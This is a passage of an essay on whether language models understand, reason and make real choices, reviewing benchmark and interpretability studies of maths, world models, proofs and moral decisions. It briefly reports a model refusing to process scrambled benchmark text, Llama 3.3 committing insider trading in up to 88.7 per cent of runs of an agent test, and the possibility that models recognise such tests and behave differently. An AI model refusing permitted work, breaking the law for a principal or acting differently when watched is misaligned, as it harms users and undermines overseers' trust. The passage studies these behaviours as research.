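Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that AI systems can mimic consciousness much as a harmless insect's stripes mimic those of a dangerous one. When a system has the outward signs of consciousness because of how those signs affect users, we can't infer that it is conscious without further argument. They don't conclude that the system is unconscious, just as mimicry doesn't make stripes evidence that an insect is harmless.

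Extending their argument to understanding works better for some signs than for others. The persona in the Turing test is mimicry in their sense, since the slang was there for its effect on the judge. Training on human ratings can have a similar result. If raters prefer answers that sound thoughtful, a model will learn to sound thoughtful, whether or not it also learns to think. But developers also reward models when a program runs or a proof passes an automatic check. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes both kinds of training. A model's success with a proof checker is harder to dismiss as mimicry, because the result doesn't depend on how thoughtful the proof sounds.

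Understanding is also harder to fake than consciousness. Perhaps a system can describe a pain without feeling anything, much as a hoverfly can have a wasp's stripes without its sting. But it is hard to see how a system could keep correctly answering new questions about which copies a firm can safely delete without keeping track of copies, disks and what the firm needs. On an ability-based account, a system that imitated understanding this well would actually understand.

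### When imitating something amounts to doing it

Searle often pointed out that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet. A simulated calculation, however, gives a real answer. For example, a child who has copied the steps of long multiplication from a teacher without knowing why they work can still find that 347 × 28 is 9,716.

Kempt and Lavie argue that reasoning, like multiplication, can be purely a matter of behaviour. They define reasoning as solving problems or producing new information through one's own intellectual capacity. A model that has learned to imitate people thinking aloud can try a line of thought, find the mistake and correct it, and so give a better answer. In their view, imitation of this kind is a form of reasoning. They add that people also learn many ways of reasoning by copying others before they grasp the principles.

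Kempt and Lavie keep the distinction between real and simulated when it comes to understanding, though their title might suggest that it has disappeared. They hold that models reason without understanding, which makes the models' reasoning brittle and leads to errors of common sense. The child with the multiplication method shows how this is possible. She gets the right product, but if she misplaces a zero, she may not see that 97,160 is far too large. Testers can look for the errors that Kempt and Lavie predict, and if those errors became rare, Kempt and Lavie's own reason for denying that models understand would become weaker.

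Choice is harder to classify. An assistant could write out a deliberation about the folder in a form copied from human examples. If it would have refused regardless of what it wrote, the text is like the simulated storm. If the deliberation determines what the assistant does, the assistant has gained the capacity along with the form and is no longer merely imitating.

### Is "genuine" an empty word?

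Gilestro thinks many people who call AI systems mimics could never be persuaded otherwise. They start by assuming that some kinds of thing cannot be intelligent, and when one behaves intelligently, they reclassify the behaviour as imitation. He sees the same form of argument in the case of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman whose poems Boston printers refused to publish in 1772 because they didn't believe she had written them. Eighteen prominent men questioned her and attested that she had. Thomas Jefferson still denied she was a poet, without saying what a poem of hers would have to contain to change his mind. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing the arguments, not the wrongs.

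He supports the charge with Ockham's razor, the principle that a theory should not include more entities than it needs. Let E be the extra property that is supposed to turn mimicry into "real" understanding, and let D be all the evidence about a system's behaviour and internal workings. Bayes' theorem says how D should change the odds of E:

P(E | D) / P(not E | D) = [P(D | E) / P(D | not E)] × [P(E) / P(not E)]

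If E makes no difference to what we should expect to observe, the first bracket on the right equals 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who starts by giving E odds of 1 to 99 will still give it those odds after any experiment. Gilestro compares such a property to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off.

The mathematics shows that no evidence could count for or against E. The razor is a good reason to leave E out of a scientific theory, but it doesn't prove that nothing has E. Gilestro also limits his claim to intelligence, understood as flexible success at achieving goals in varied and new situations. He sets consciousness aside and accepts that someone may reasonably be undecided about whether a model's words have meaning or whether the model has goals of its own. His argument therefore can't establish that a model chooses.

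It applies very differently to the sceptics discussed here. Block's distinction survives because anyone who opened his machine would find a lookup table. Schwitzgebel and Pober don't posit a hidden essence either. They explain why one body of evidence is weak, which leaves room for other evidence. Gilestro imagines that the same language model had arrived on an alien probe, and suspects that many people would then be readier to call it intelligent. If so, they may have a good reason, because a probe that had never encountered human writing could not have copied our way of explaining decisions, as a model trained on that writing could. Gilestro accepts that a system's history is real evidence.

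Searle's position is harder to defend because he would deny understanding to a computer that matched a person in every answer and in how its internal processing was organised, so no test of those things could change his verdict. His best defence is that each of us can tell from our own case that understanding English is different from shuffling unknown characters. That difference is real, but it comes with many others, since Searle can translate an English sentence, act on it and notice when it is false, while the man in the room can do none of this with the Chinese. To show that understanding is something beyond these abilities, Searle would need a case in which all of them were present without understanding. The whole room is supposed to be that case, but whether it lacks understanding is the point in dispute.

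Gilestro asks sceptics to name a measurable result that would change their minds. They must choose it before the evidence arrives, and it must also count as evidence in a human or an animal. A sceptic about the backup assistant could, for example, agree in advance to say that it understands why the backup matters if it decides correctly in fifty unfamiliar storage cases written after its training ended, and if suppressing its internal representation of the folder as the only copy also stops it from refusing.

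Another question on Gilestro's checklist is whether a sceptic would apply the same standard to people. Employers trust administrators with backups without examining their brains. The sceptic can reply that the same performance may be weaker evidence about a model than about a person, as with the bar exam.

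## Experiments that change the problem: do models apply what they can define?

Testing the backup assistant on fifty unfamiliar storage cases would show whether it can apply a principle outside the situations where it learned that principle. A perturbation test changes only superficial details of the task, for instance by renaming the folder or translating the request into Finnish. In a transfer test, the same principle applies to a different task, so the assistant might have to write the firm's deletion policy instead of answering a request. An assistant that decides from the principle should handle both tests, while one that learned which words tend to come before a refusal should do worse.

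A fall in performance on a changed problem means little unless the new version is no harder for unrelated reasons and the fall is larger than chance would produce. An influential test of school mathematics had trouble with both conditions.

### New names, numbers and layouts

GSM-Symbolic (2025) turned 100 school maths problems into a benchmark by making 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The 25 models tested did worse on the new versions, and the paper concluded that they were not really reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of these models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. A sample of 100 problems is small, so scores vary by chance. A model with a 90 per cent chance of solving each problem will score 87 or lower about one time in five. The new versions also contained larger numbers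 on average, and allowing for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. People can also make more slips with larger numbers while still knowing how to solve the problem.

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*. They kept the numbers in problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school pupils, but scrambled the text in 13 ways, such as spelling every word backwards or mixing two problems together. Where the text needed decoding, the prompt explained how. GPT-5.4 lost only 3 per cent of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 per cent, mostly because it refused to process scrambled text. Models with openly available weights lost up to 54 per cent, so some of them are still fragile in the way the older models were.

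The strongest models still fail partly because they have trouble reading the problems. On one year's problems, with the mathematics unchanged, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99 per cent when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65 per cent when it ran up and down the columns.

Models have more trouble with changes that conflict with what they have learned. *A2RBench* (2026) replaced the familiar symbols in abstract puzzles with others, and scores fell by 17.7 percentage points for GPT-5 and 4.6 for Gemini 3 Pro. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) gave models tables with altered facts and asked the same questions as before. GPT-5.4-Mini lost nothing when it had to read a single cell, but it lost 10 points on questions that needed more steps and 19 on the hardest. The model could evidently follow an altered table, so it may sometimes have returned to the remembered fact partway through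 an answer. Even a 5 per cent chance of doing so at each step would make a four-step answer wrong 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19 per cent of the time. A backup assistant with this weakness might read that both copies are on the same disk and, a few steps later, reason as though they were on separate ones.

### Potemkin understanding

An exam includes only a tiny fraction of the questions it could. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a small number of regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a couple of questions will expose the mistake.

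Their definition makes this exact. Let X be all the strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of it. An interpretation is a function f that gives each string a 1 if it is valid and a 0 if it isn't. The correct interpretation is f\*, and Fₕ is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S for which the following holds:

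if f ∈ Fₕ and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A person who answers a keystone correctly has therefore understood the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S but f ≠ f\*. The name alludes to the sham villages of Russian legend. Keystones are a valid test of models if models misunderstand a concept only in ways that some person would.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether seven models could apply concepts they could define, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They used each concept's definition as its keystone, and the models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. The models then had to judge whether something was an example of the concept, write an example under set constraints, and edit an example so that it fitted or stopped fitting the concept. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme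 correctly, filled in a poem with words that didn't rhyme, and then correctly identified that they didn't.

The potemkin rate is how often a model answers incorrectly about concepts it has defined correctly. In classification, guessing is wrong half the time, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to give guessing a score of 1.

| | Classify | Write | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potemkin rate, all seven models | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
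| Lowest rate | 0.47 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.23 (Claude 3.5) | 0.29 (Claude 3.5) |
| Highest rate | 0.66 (Qwen2-VL) | 0.62 (Qwen2-VL) | 0.52 (Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-R1) |
| Share of answers actually wrong | About 28% | 40% | 40% |

A model might fail these tasks because it has a stable but mistaken idea, like the person with the eight-syllable line, or because it has no stable idea at all. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation which it was. The incoherence score across nine models was 0.22. This figure is also doubled, so the models contradicted themselves about 11 per cent of the time. GPT-4o did so in 32 per cent of cases and o3-mini in fewer than 2 per cent.

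In another experiment, a model that had answered an exam question correctly had to write related questions, answer them and grade the answers. One model correctly said that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then failed to accept its own answer. The models' grades contradicted their own answers about 31 per cent of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call the resulting rate of 0.62 a lower bound, because a model might also approve a wrong answer. But it is a lower bound on errors rather than on misunderstanding, since it counts careless slips as well as confused ideas. The results for o3-mini support this caution, because it almost never rejected its own examples yet did slightly worse than average on this measure.

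The weakest part of the study is its assumption about people. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human comparison group. If people who could define Pareto optimality also misjudged 28 per cent of the examples, the definition wouldn't be a keystone, and the models' mistakes wouldn't distinguish them from people. The post's author doubts that people would do so badly, but nobody measured how they would do. The post also objects that doubling inflates the rates, which is fair for classification, but it wrongly halves the rates for writing and editing too.

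Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer the objection about keystones. When they required a model to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept, its later performance improved only modestly. This makes it less likely that the definition was too easy a question, but it doesn't show how people would have done.

### The gap in newer models, and in people

Several studies from 2026 look for similar gaps with other tasks. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares models' ability to say what a character in a story knows or believes with their ability to use that information. A model with this gap might say that a shopper doesn't know the milk is sour, and then predict that she will put it back on the shelf. On one set of stories the gap ranged from 21 to 72 points, and a Llama model scored 99.4 per cent on recognising mental states but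 27.5 per cent on applying them. On another set the gap was at most 8.5 points, and on a third a Qwen model did better on the applied questions than on the recognition questions. Changes to the prompt or procedure recovered part of the loss, so some of these models had an ability they weren't using.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested stronger models without reasoning traces and found that they judged answers better than they listed them. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 were right 93 to 96 per cent of the time when they judged whether an answer was acceptable. When they had to list the acceptable answers themselves, GPT-5.1 did 26 points worse and Claude 8 points worse on one type of problem, and both did much worse on code. People have a similar gap. Most Americans would recognise the name of any US state, but many would leave some out of a list of all fifty.

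People also do worse on some problems when only the surface changes. In a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other", and most get it wrong. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over the legal age, although the logic is the same. The usual conclusion is that people's reasoning depends partly on familiar content, not that they can't reason. GPT-5's worse performance on unfamiliar symbols should be interpreted the same way unless its errors turn out to be of a kind that people don't make.

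Other failures have little to do with understanding. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tests whether GPT-5.5 and two other models can copy about 1,000 letters, all a or b, in a pattern that almost repeats. A person could understand this task and still easily lose their place, and a photocopier would copy the letters correctly without understanding anything.

### Taxi routes and the missing map

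The invented roads across Central Park come from an experiment that Vafa, Chen and colleagues reported in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained some networks on shortest routes and others on random walks, and nearly all the turns the networks predicted were legal.

A high share of legal moves is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a program can achieve it without keeping any record of the board. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

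Vafa and colleagues therefore looked further ahead, testing whether each network allowed the same continuations after two routes that reach the same corner on the way to the same destination. The network trained on random walks scored 0.50, where 1 is perfect, and the one trained on shortest routes scored 0.10. They also forced the networks to take detours. When they forced a random legal turn at 1 per cent of steps, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99 to 69 per cent. The random-walk network was less affected, with 74 per cent of its routes valid even when they forced turns at three-quarters of the steps. They concluded that neither network had recovered the street map.

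Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. They could read the taxi's position from the network's internal activity with at least 90 per cent accuracy at 99.6 per cent of corners. The network also used this information. When they changed the internal position to a different corner beside the destination, the network chose the correct turn from the new corner in 93 per cent of 200 trials, and never did so without the change.

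The network failed to keep track of where it was. Its training rides began 9 moves from the destination, whereas the test rides typically began 32 moves away and could wander for much longer. Late in such a ride, the signal for the current corner grew weak and signals for other corners interfered with it. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. An attempt to turn into a street that doesn't exist is therefore not enough to show that the network's map is wrong.

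Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, and the network had the right corner for both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the same-corner test. The test was measuring how hard the rides were, so we can't infer from the impossible roads that this network had no coherent world model.

In the shortest-route networks, by contrast, Beckmann and colleagues could read position reliably at only 13 to 17 per cent of corners, so these networks do seem to produce almost perfect routes without a full map. The detour test had ranked the networks correctly but couldn't show why any of them failed. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that deeper networks did substantially better on the taxi task, so a failure by one design doesn't show what this kind of training can achieve.

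### Planets without gravity

Orbits provide a closer test of the difference between knowing what happens and understanding why. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which predicts their paths without explaining them. Isaac Newton explained the paths with a force F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

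Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on planets' positions in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted new positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. One made the force depend on cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and ignored distance. The search method could find Newton's law, since it recovered the law from a simple predictor that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

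*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network began with no information that neighbouring bins were close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training. A network given 100 past positions then encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost exactly, while one given only the last two encoded the force almost exactly.

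The ellipse network also made better long-range predictions, so training on prediction alone may favour Kepler's laws over Newton's. But only Newton's law predicts how the orbit would change if the sun lost half its mass. Even the network that encoded force could not have learned this, because every simulated sun had the same pull. Liu and colleagues read the force from inside the network but did not test whether the network could use it in a new task, the test that the earlier network failed.

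Vafa and colleagues ran a small version of their test on language models. They gave 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, along with the force at ten of those positions, and asked for the force at the others. Anyone who recognised the numbers as gravitational forces could have calculated the rest from a single value, since doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Most of the predictions were poor. The prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the models may have been able to state Newton's law but failed to recognise that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models are from 2025.

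### Proofs that nobody had written

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from mathematics. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true minimum to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026) describes an AI-generated proof, released by OpenAI that month, that the minimum is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. A system that repeated what mathematicians had written would have given 2.37 as the best known value or 2 as the likely minimum.

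In October, AI had also disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve. Many other results had assumed the hypothesis was true. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) reports that one of the company's internal models found the core algorithm of the disproof with no human input.

These results refute retrieval as a general explanation of what models produce, because a model can't copy a proof that nobody has written. Blind search can't explain the proofs either, because there are far too many possible texts to go through, as with Block's table of conversations. The models must therefore have some way of picking out promising steps.

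A sceptic can still say that the models recombine general patterns of proof. Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports evidence against this too in *The Mathocalypse*. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, said that OpenAI's AI-generated proof of it uses a completely new construction. But human mathematicians also build on familiar techniques, and there is no agreed point at which a new combination stops being imitation.

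The proofs are also evidence about Potemkin understanding. OpenAI put the Unique Games proof into Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. A long proof uses its definitions repeatedly, and Lean rejects it if even one use is wrong, so a model that could only recite the definitions wouldn't pass the check. But a model can use the checker to discard its failures and try again, so you can't tell from a finished proof how often the model misapplied a definition along the way.

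The proofs are weak evidence of choice, since a model can be very good at solving problems set by others without valuing the solutions. They also don't show how well a model understands why its theorem is true. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accept that AI can solve major problems, but say that solving them is only a proxy for understanding. When a person finds a proof, we assume that they could also explain what each assumption is for. Mancoridis and colleagues give a reason not to assume this about a model. A mathematician could check by removing one assumption from the theorem and asking the model, without giving it access to Lean, which step of the proof no longer works. On an ability-based account, a model that could answer many such questions would understand the theorem, however it had learned to prove things.

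## Experiments on moral decisions: are verdicts tied to reasons?

A program can check a mathematical proof, but not whether an assistant was right to put former customers' privacy ahead of a firm's records. A model's scores for mathematics and coding aren't a good guide either, since Scale AI's *MoReBench* found that they had little correlation with its scores for moral reasoning. Researchers therefore need other ways to find out whether a model's moral verdicts depend on the reasons that would justify them.

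### Performance, competence and the facsimile problem

In a February 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues distinguished moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them based on morally relevant considerations. According to Freire and colleagues, the distinction goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky's contrast between what speakers know about their language and how they use it. We often infer moral competence from a person's good decisions. That inference is less secure for a model because it is hard to tell whether the model is reasoning morally or imitating moral reasoning, a difficulty called the facsimile problem.

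Haas and colleagues recommend adversarial tests, designed to make a facsimile fail. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the researchers works, these tests need questions that models haven't seen and whose expected answers are hard to guess. One example involves artificial insemination and a very strange family tree. A model that had only learned which words go with condemnation might condemn the case because it resembles incest, overlooking that insemination involves no sex between relatives.

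Failing such a test is evidence of a facsimile. To get positive evidence of competence, a tester can use another of their proposals and vary the details of each question, only some of which matter morally. Lying to one's spouse is usually more acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but whether it happens on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A competent model would change its verdict when the party is added but not when the day changes. This test applies Woodward's question, "what if things had been different?", to moral reasons.

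Wording and format often affect models' verdicts too, though they shouldn't. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' judgements.

One difficulty is that people disagree about which details are morally relevant. Another is that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. It might reason as a utilitarian in one conversation and as a strict rule-follower in another, and so reach different verdicts. Each verdict would then rest on reasons, but the model would have no moral standpoint of its own.

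### Knowing which considerations matter

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticise existing evaluations for focusing on whether models match human judgements. Some evaluations also assess justifications, but *Position* (2026) reports that they typically check surface features such as consistency, not whether the reasoning supports the decision.

MoReBench is designed to assess moral reasoning itself. For each dilemma, philosophers wrote a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria that a good analysis should meet, and an AI judge decides whether a model's answer meets each one. Leading models scored only about 60 to 75 per cent. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that these scores are too low because nobody can fit every relevant consideration into one answer. They asked models to write the rubrics instead, as the philosophers had. Claude Opus 4.6's rubrics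 captured 89 per cent of the content of the human ones, whereas its ordinary answers had scored 71 per cent. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the human rubrics broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting those rubrics raised models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

This is good evidence that models know which considerations people find relevant, but much weaker evidence that those considerations guide their decisions. Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a phone, captured 81 per cent of the human rubrics, although its ordinary answers scored only 54 per cent. If a model this small does almost as well as the strongest ones, writing a rubric probably depends largely on recalling what people usually say about a type of dilemma, which a facsimile could also do.

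Finding the relevant considerations is harder when nobody has pointed them out. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object that most tests use ready-made scenarios that highlight the moral features. In their experiments, models did better than non-expert people on standard scenarios, but several did worse when irrelevant detail hid the important facts. The backup assistant faces this harder task, because a request to free up space doesn't mention that one of the folders is the only copy.

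### The same dilemma in different words

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested decisions instead of analyses. Nine models played an AI agent in three scripted situations, each ending in a single choice:

- An agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak. It can act at once or follow its instructions to wait for legal review.
- A support agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who earlier declined one because of the cost.
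- An agent at a financial company can answer a question about data policy directly or send the customer a link, as its instructions prefer.

Libert and colleagues tested whether a model's choices formed a coherent policy, meaning that they changed when the morally relevant facts changed and otherwise stayed the same. They did not score which option the model chose, because both options are defensible in each case. They set four conditions for a coherent policy.

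| Condition | What it requires | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict stability | Rewording the situation doesn't change how often the agent makes each choice | It stops the leak under one wording and waits under another |
| Monotonicity | As the stakes rise, the rate of a choice moves in one direction or stays put | It recommends a cheap upgrade, rejects a dearer one and recommends the dearest |
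| Decisiveness | At a given level of stakes, the agent nearly always makes the same choice | It answers the policy question about half the time |
| Pareto viability | The agent takes an option that everyone affected prefers and every authority permits | It still waits for legal review after its manager has told it to act |

Libert and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of each situation at five levels of stakes and ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times. To test Pareto viability, they added facts that settled the dilemma one way or the other and ran the resulting 50 combinations 20 times each. Each model therefore had 3,500 runs per situation and 10,500 in total.

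Rates will differ a little between paraphrases by chance, so the stability score subtracts the variation that chance would produce. Suppose that at one level of stakes, an agent stops the leak at rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 under the five paraphrases. The average is 0.5, and the variance between paraphrases is

[(−0.4)² + (−0.3)² + 0.4² + 0.3² + 0²] / 4 = 0.125

If wording made no difference, 100 runs per paraphrase would still produce a variance of about 0.5 × 0.5 / 100 = 0.0025. The wording therefore accounts for 0.125 − 0.0025 = 0.1225. The largest possible variance with five paraphrases is 0.30, which occurs when the agent always acts under two of them and never under the other three. If the result were the same at every level of stakes, the stability score would be

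S = 1 − √(0.1225 / 0.30) ≈ 0.36

where 1 means that wording has no effect.

The monotonicity score divides the net change in a rate by its total movement. If an agent recommends the upgrade at rates of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 as the price rises, the net change is 0.5 and the total movement is 0.9, so the score is about 0.56 before a correction for chance. Decisiveness is the average of 1 − 4p(1 − p) over the levels of stakes, where p is the rate at each level. The value for a level is 0 when p = 0.5 and 1 when p is 0 or 1. Pareto viability is 2c − 1, where c is the share of correct choices once the added facts settle the dilemma. The overall score is the geometric mean of the four, so it is zero if the agent fails completely on any one condition.

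The decisiveness score is flawed because p is averaged over all five paraphrases. An agent that always acted under three paraphrases and never under the other two would have p = 0.6 and a decisiveness of only 0.04, even though its choice never varied within any one paraphrase. Some of the apparent indecision may therefore be sensitivity to wording that is being counted a second time.

No model met all four conditions in all three situations. For eight of the nine models, rewording alone changed how often they made a given choice by more than 50 percentage points at some level of stakes. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the change was 99 points, meaning it almost always made the choice under one wording and almost never under another. Good results in one situation didn't carry over to the next. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 overall on the chemical leak but 0.21 on the data policy. Models did best on monotonicity,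 scoring below 0.9 in only 5 of 27 cases, so higher stakes tended to move their decisions in a consistent direction.

The data policy case shows why stable choices are not necessarily based on reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the customer's question directly at every level of stakes, so it scored perfectly for decisiveness. But it sometimes still did so after the legal team had reported errors in the documents and the customer had asked to read the policy online. It chose correctly in only about 72 per cent of the runs where the facts settled the matter. This resembles the behaviour of the rats that kept pressing the lever for food that had become aversive, although Claude may instead just have valued openness too much.

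GPT-5.4 showed the opposite pattern. Its decisions on the data policy were erratic while the dilemma was open, but it got a perfect score once the added facts settled the dilemma. A system that responds to reasons could behave like this if it had no stable way to decide when the reasons were balanced. But the added facts included explicit permission from the authorities, so an agent that did whatever it had permission to do would also have scored well.

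Three situations are too few to support Libert and colleagues' conclusion that agents built on language models are "not currently the kind of object to which alignment can meaningfully apply", especially as four models scored 0.98 or more on the chemical leak. The researchers also chose dilemmas with evenly matched options, where a small influence can change the decision. The agent had to decide at once in a scripted scene and couldn't investigate further. The results show that wording can outweigh everything else in a close case, but not how often it would do so in ordinary work.

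Libert and colleagues offer two explanations of the instability, and their data fit both. A model may have a policy that competing objectives and incidental differences in wording obscure, or it may have no underlying policy. Smolin and Wilder found that a single number predicts capable models' answers about a case, which gives some support to the first explanation, but only for questions of fact.

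Libert and colleagues also reran a published test in which an AI agent is tempted to trade on inside information. Llama 3.3's rate of insider trading ranged from 0 to 88.7 per cent across versions that differed only in details such as names, formatting and wording. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never broke the law in any of their 27,000 runs. They may have had a firm disposition against insider trading, or training may have taught them to recognise this test and refuse. This is the facsimile problem again, and further rewording can't solve it, because every version kept the structure of the published scenario.

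These experiments had no human comparison group, and people are also sensitive to wording. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that threatened 600 lives. Of those told that the safer programme would "save" 200 people, 72 per cent chose it. Of those told that 400 people would "die" under the same programme, 22 per cent chose it. Because each wording went to a different group, these figures don't show how often one person would have switched. The rewording also shifted the emphasis from gains to losses, whereas changing only a company's name significantly altered Llama's behaviour. Even so, we can't use instability under rewording to rule out choosing for reasons unless we are prepared to rule it out for many people as well.

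### Defending a verdict under questioning

In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) also tested how well the same nine models could argue. They reasoned that an imitation should break down when someone challenges the particular steps of its argument. They gave the models 200 dilemmas with no clearly right answer and took two texts from each response, the reasoning before the verdict and the justification given with it.

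An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the main type of argument in each text. It normally chose from 13 types described by the philosopher Douglas Walton and colleagues, such as arguments from consequences, from analogy or from an established rule. Each type has critical questions that anyone using the argument should be able to answer. The judge adapted these questions to the dilemma, and the model then had to answer them. For example, if the backup assistant argued from the consequences of deletion, it might have to say how likely the loss was and whether keeping the folder could also do harm.

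Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then scored the answers on three criteria from the philosopher Trudy Govier: whether the claims were acceptable, whether they were relevant to the conclusion, and whether together they gave sufficient grounds for it. An answer got 0 for a criterion it didn't meet, 0.5 for one it partly met and 1 for one it fully met. The judges also scored each defence as a whole. Both judges scored 3,389 defences, giving 6,778 sets of scores.

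The models defended themselves well, with average scores from 0.71 for Llama 3.3 to 0.89 for GPT-5.4. Their answers were almost always relevant. When a defence failed, it was usually because it gave insufficient grounds. These weaker defences contained more words such as "might" and "could" and tended to narrow the original claim. Only 2.1 per cent of the scores recorded a model contradicting or abandoning its argument. Narrowing a claim can be a reasonable response to a good objection or a way to avoid committing to anything, and Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring doesn't distinguish the two.

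They take the results as evidence against a strong version of the facsimile hypothesis, on which a model's argument fails once someone questions its steps. The results do show that models can produce more than a plausible opening statement. But human writing is full of objections and replies, so a model might also have learned to imitate a person defending a position. A useful control would be to make each model defend the opposite verdict against the same kind of questioning. If a model did equally well, the quality of its defence would be little evidence of why it had reached its own verdict.

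Henselmans and colleagues also compared the type of argument in a model's reasoning with the type in its justification. The two differed in at least 20 per cent of dilemmas for every model whose reasoning they could score, and in 42 per cent for Llama 3.3. Arguments from consequences made up about 8 per cent of the reasoning texts and 16 per cent of the justifications. The researchers suggest that models recast their arguments into a form that is easier to defend briefly.

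Some of this difference may come from errors by the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which assigned all the labels on its own, so there is no second set to check them against. If it labelled each text correctly 90 per cent of the time and its errors were independent, it would label both texts in a pair correctly only 81 per cent of the time (0.9²), so up to 19 per cent of pairs could differ even if the argument never changed. But random errors would not easily explain why arguments from consequences became twice as common. A new label also doesn't always mean a new reason. "Keep the folder because the firm's livelihood matters" appeals to a value, and "keep it because the firm would lose its invoices" appeals to a consequence, but both may express the same concern.

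The quality scores were checked better. The two judges agreed on whether a defence had failed any criterion 89.6 per cent of the time, and people settled the disagreements. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems because failures were rare. Two judges who each failed 18 per cent of defences at random would agree about 70 per cent of the time. Claude also judged its own defences, although GPT-5.4 found them insufficient about as often as Claude did. A deeper worry is that language models may share a preference for arguments written the way they write, and adding more language models as judges wouldn't remove it.

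### Arguing well and deciding erratically

The table combines the two studies. A higher coherence score is better, and a lower rate of failed defences is better.

| Model | Coherence score, average of three situations | Largest shift from rewording | Defences scored as failing a criterion | Argument type differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.75 | 88 points | 11.3% | 23.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.73 | 55 points | 3.3% | 21.0% |
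| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 | 99 points | 54.8% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.68 | 73 points | 50.6% | 42.0% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.67 | 46 points | 12.8% | 33.5% |
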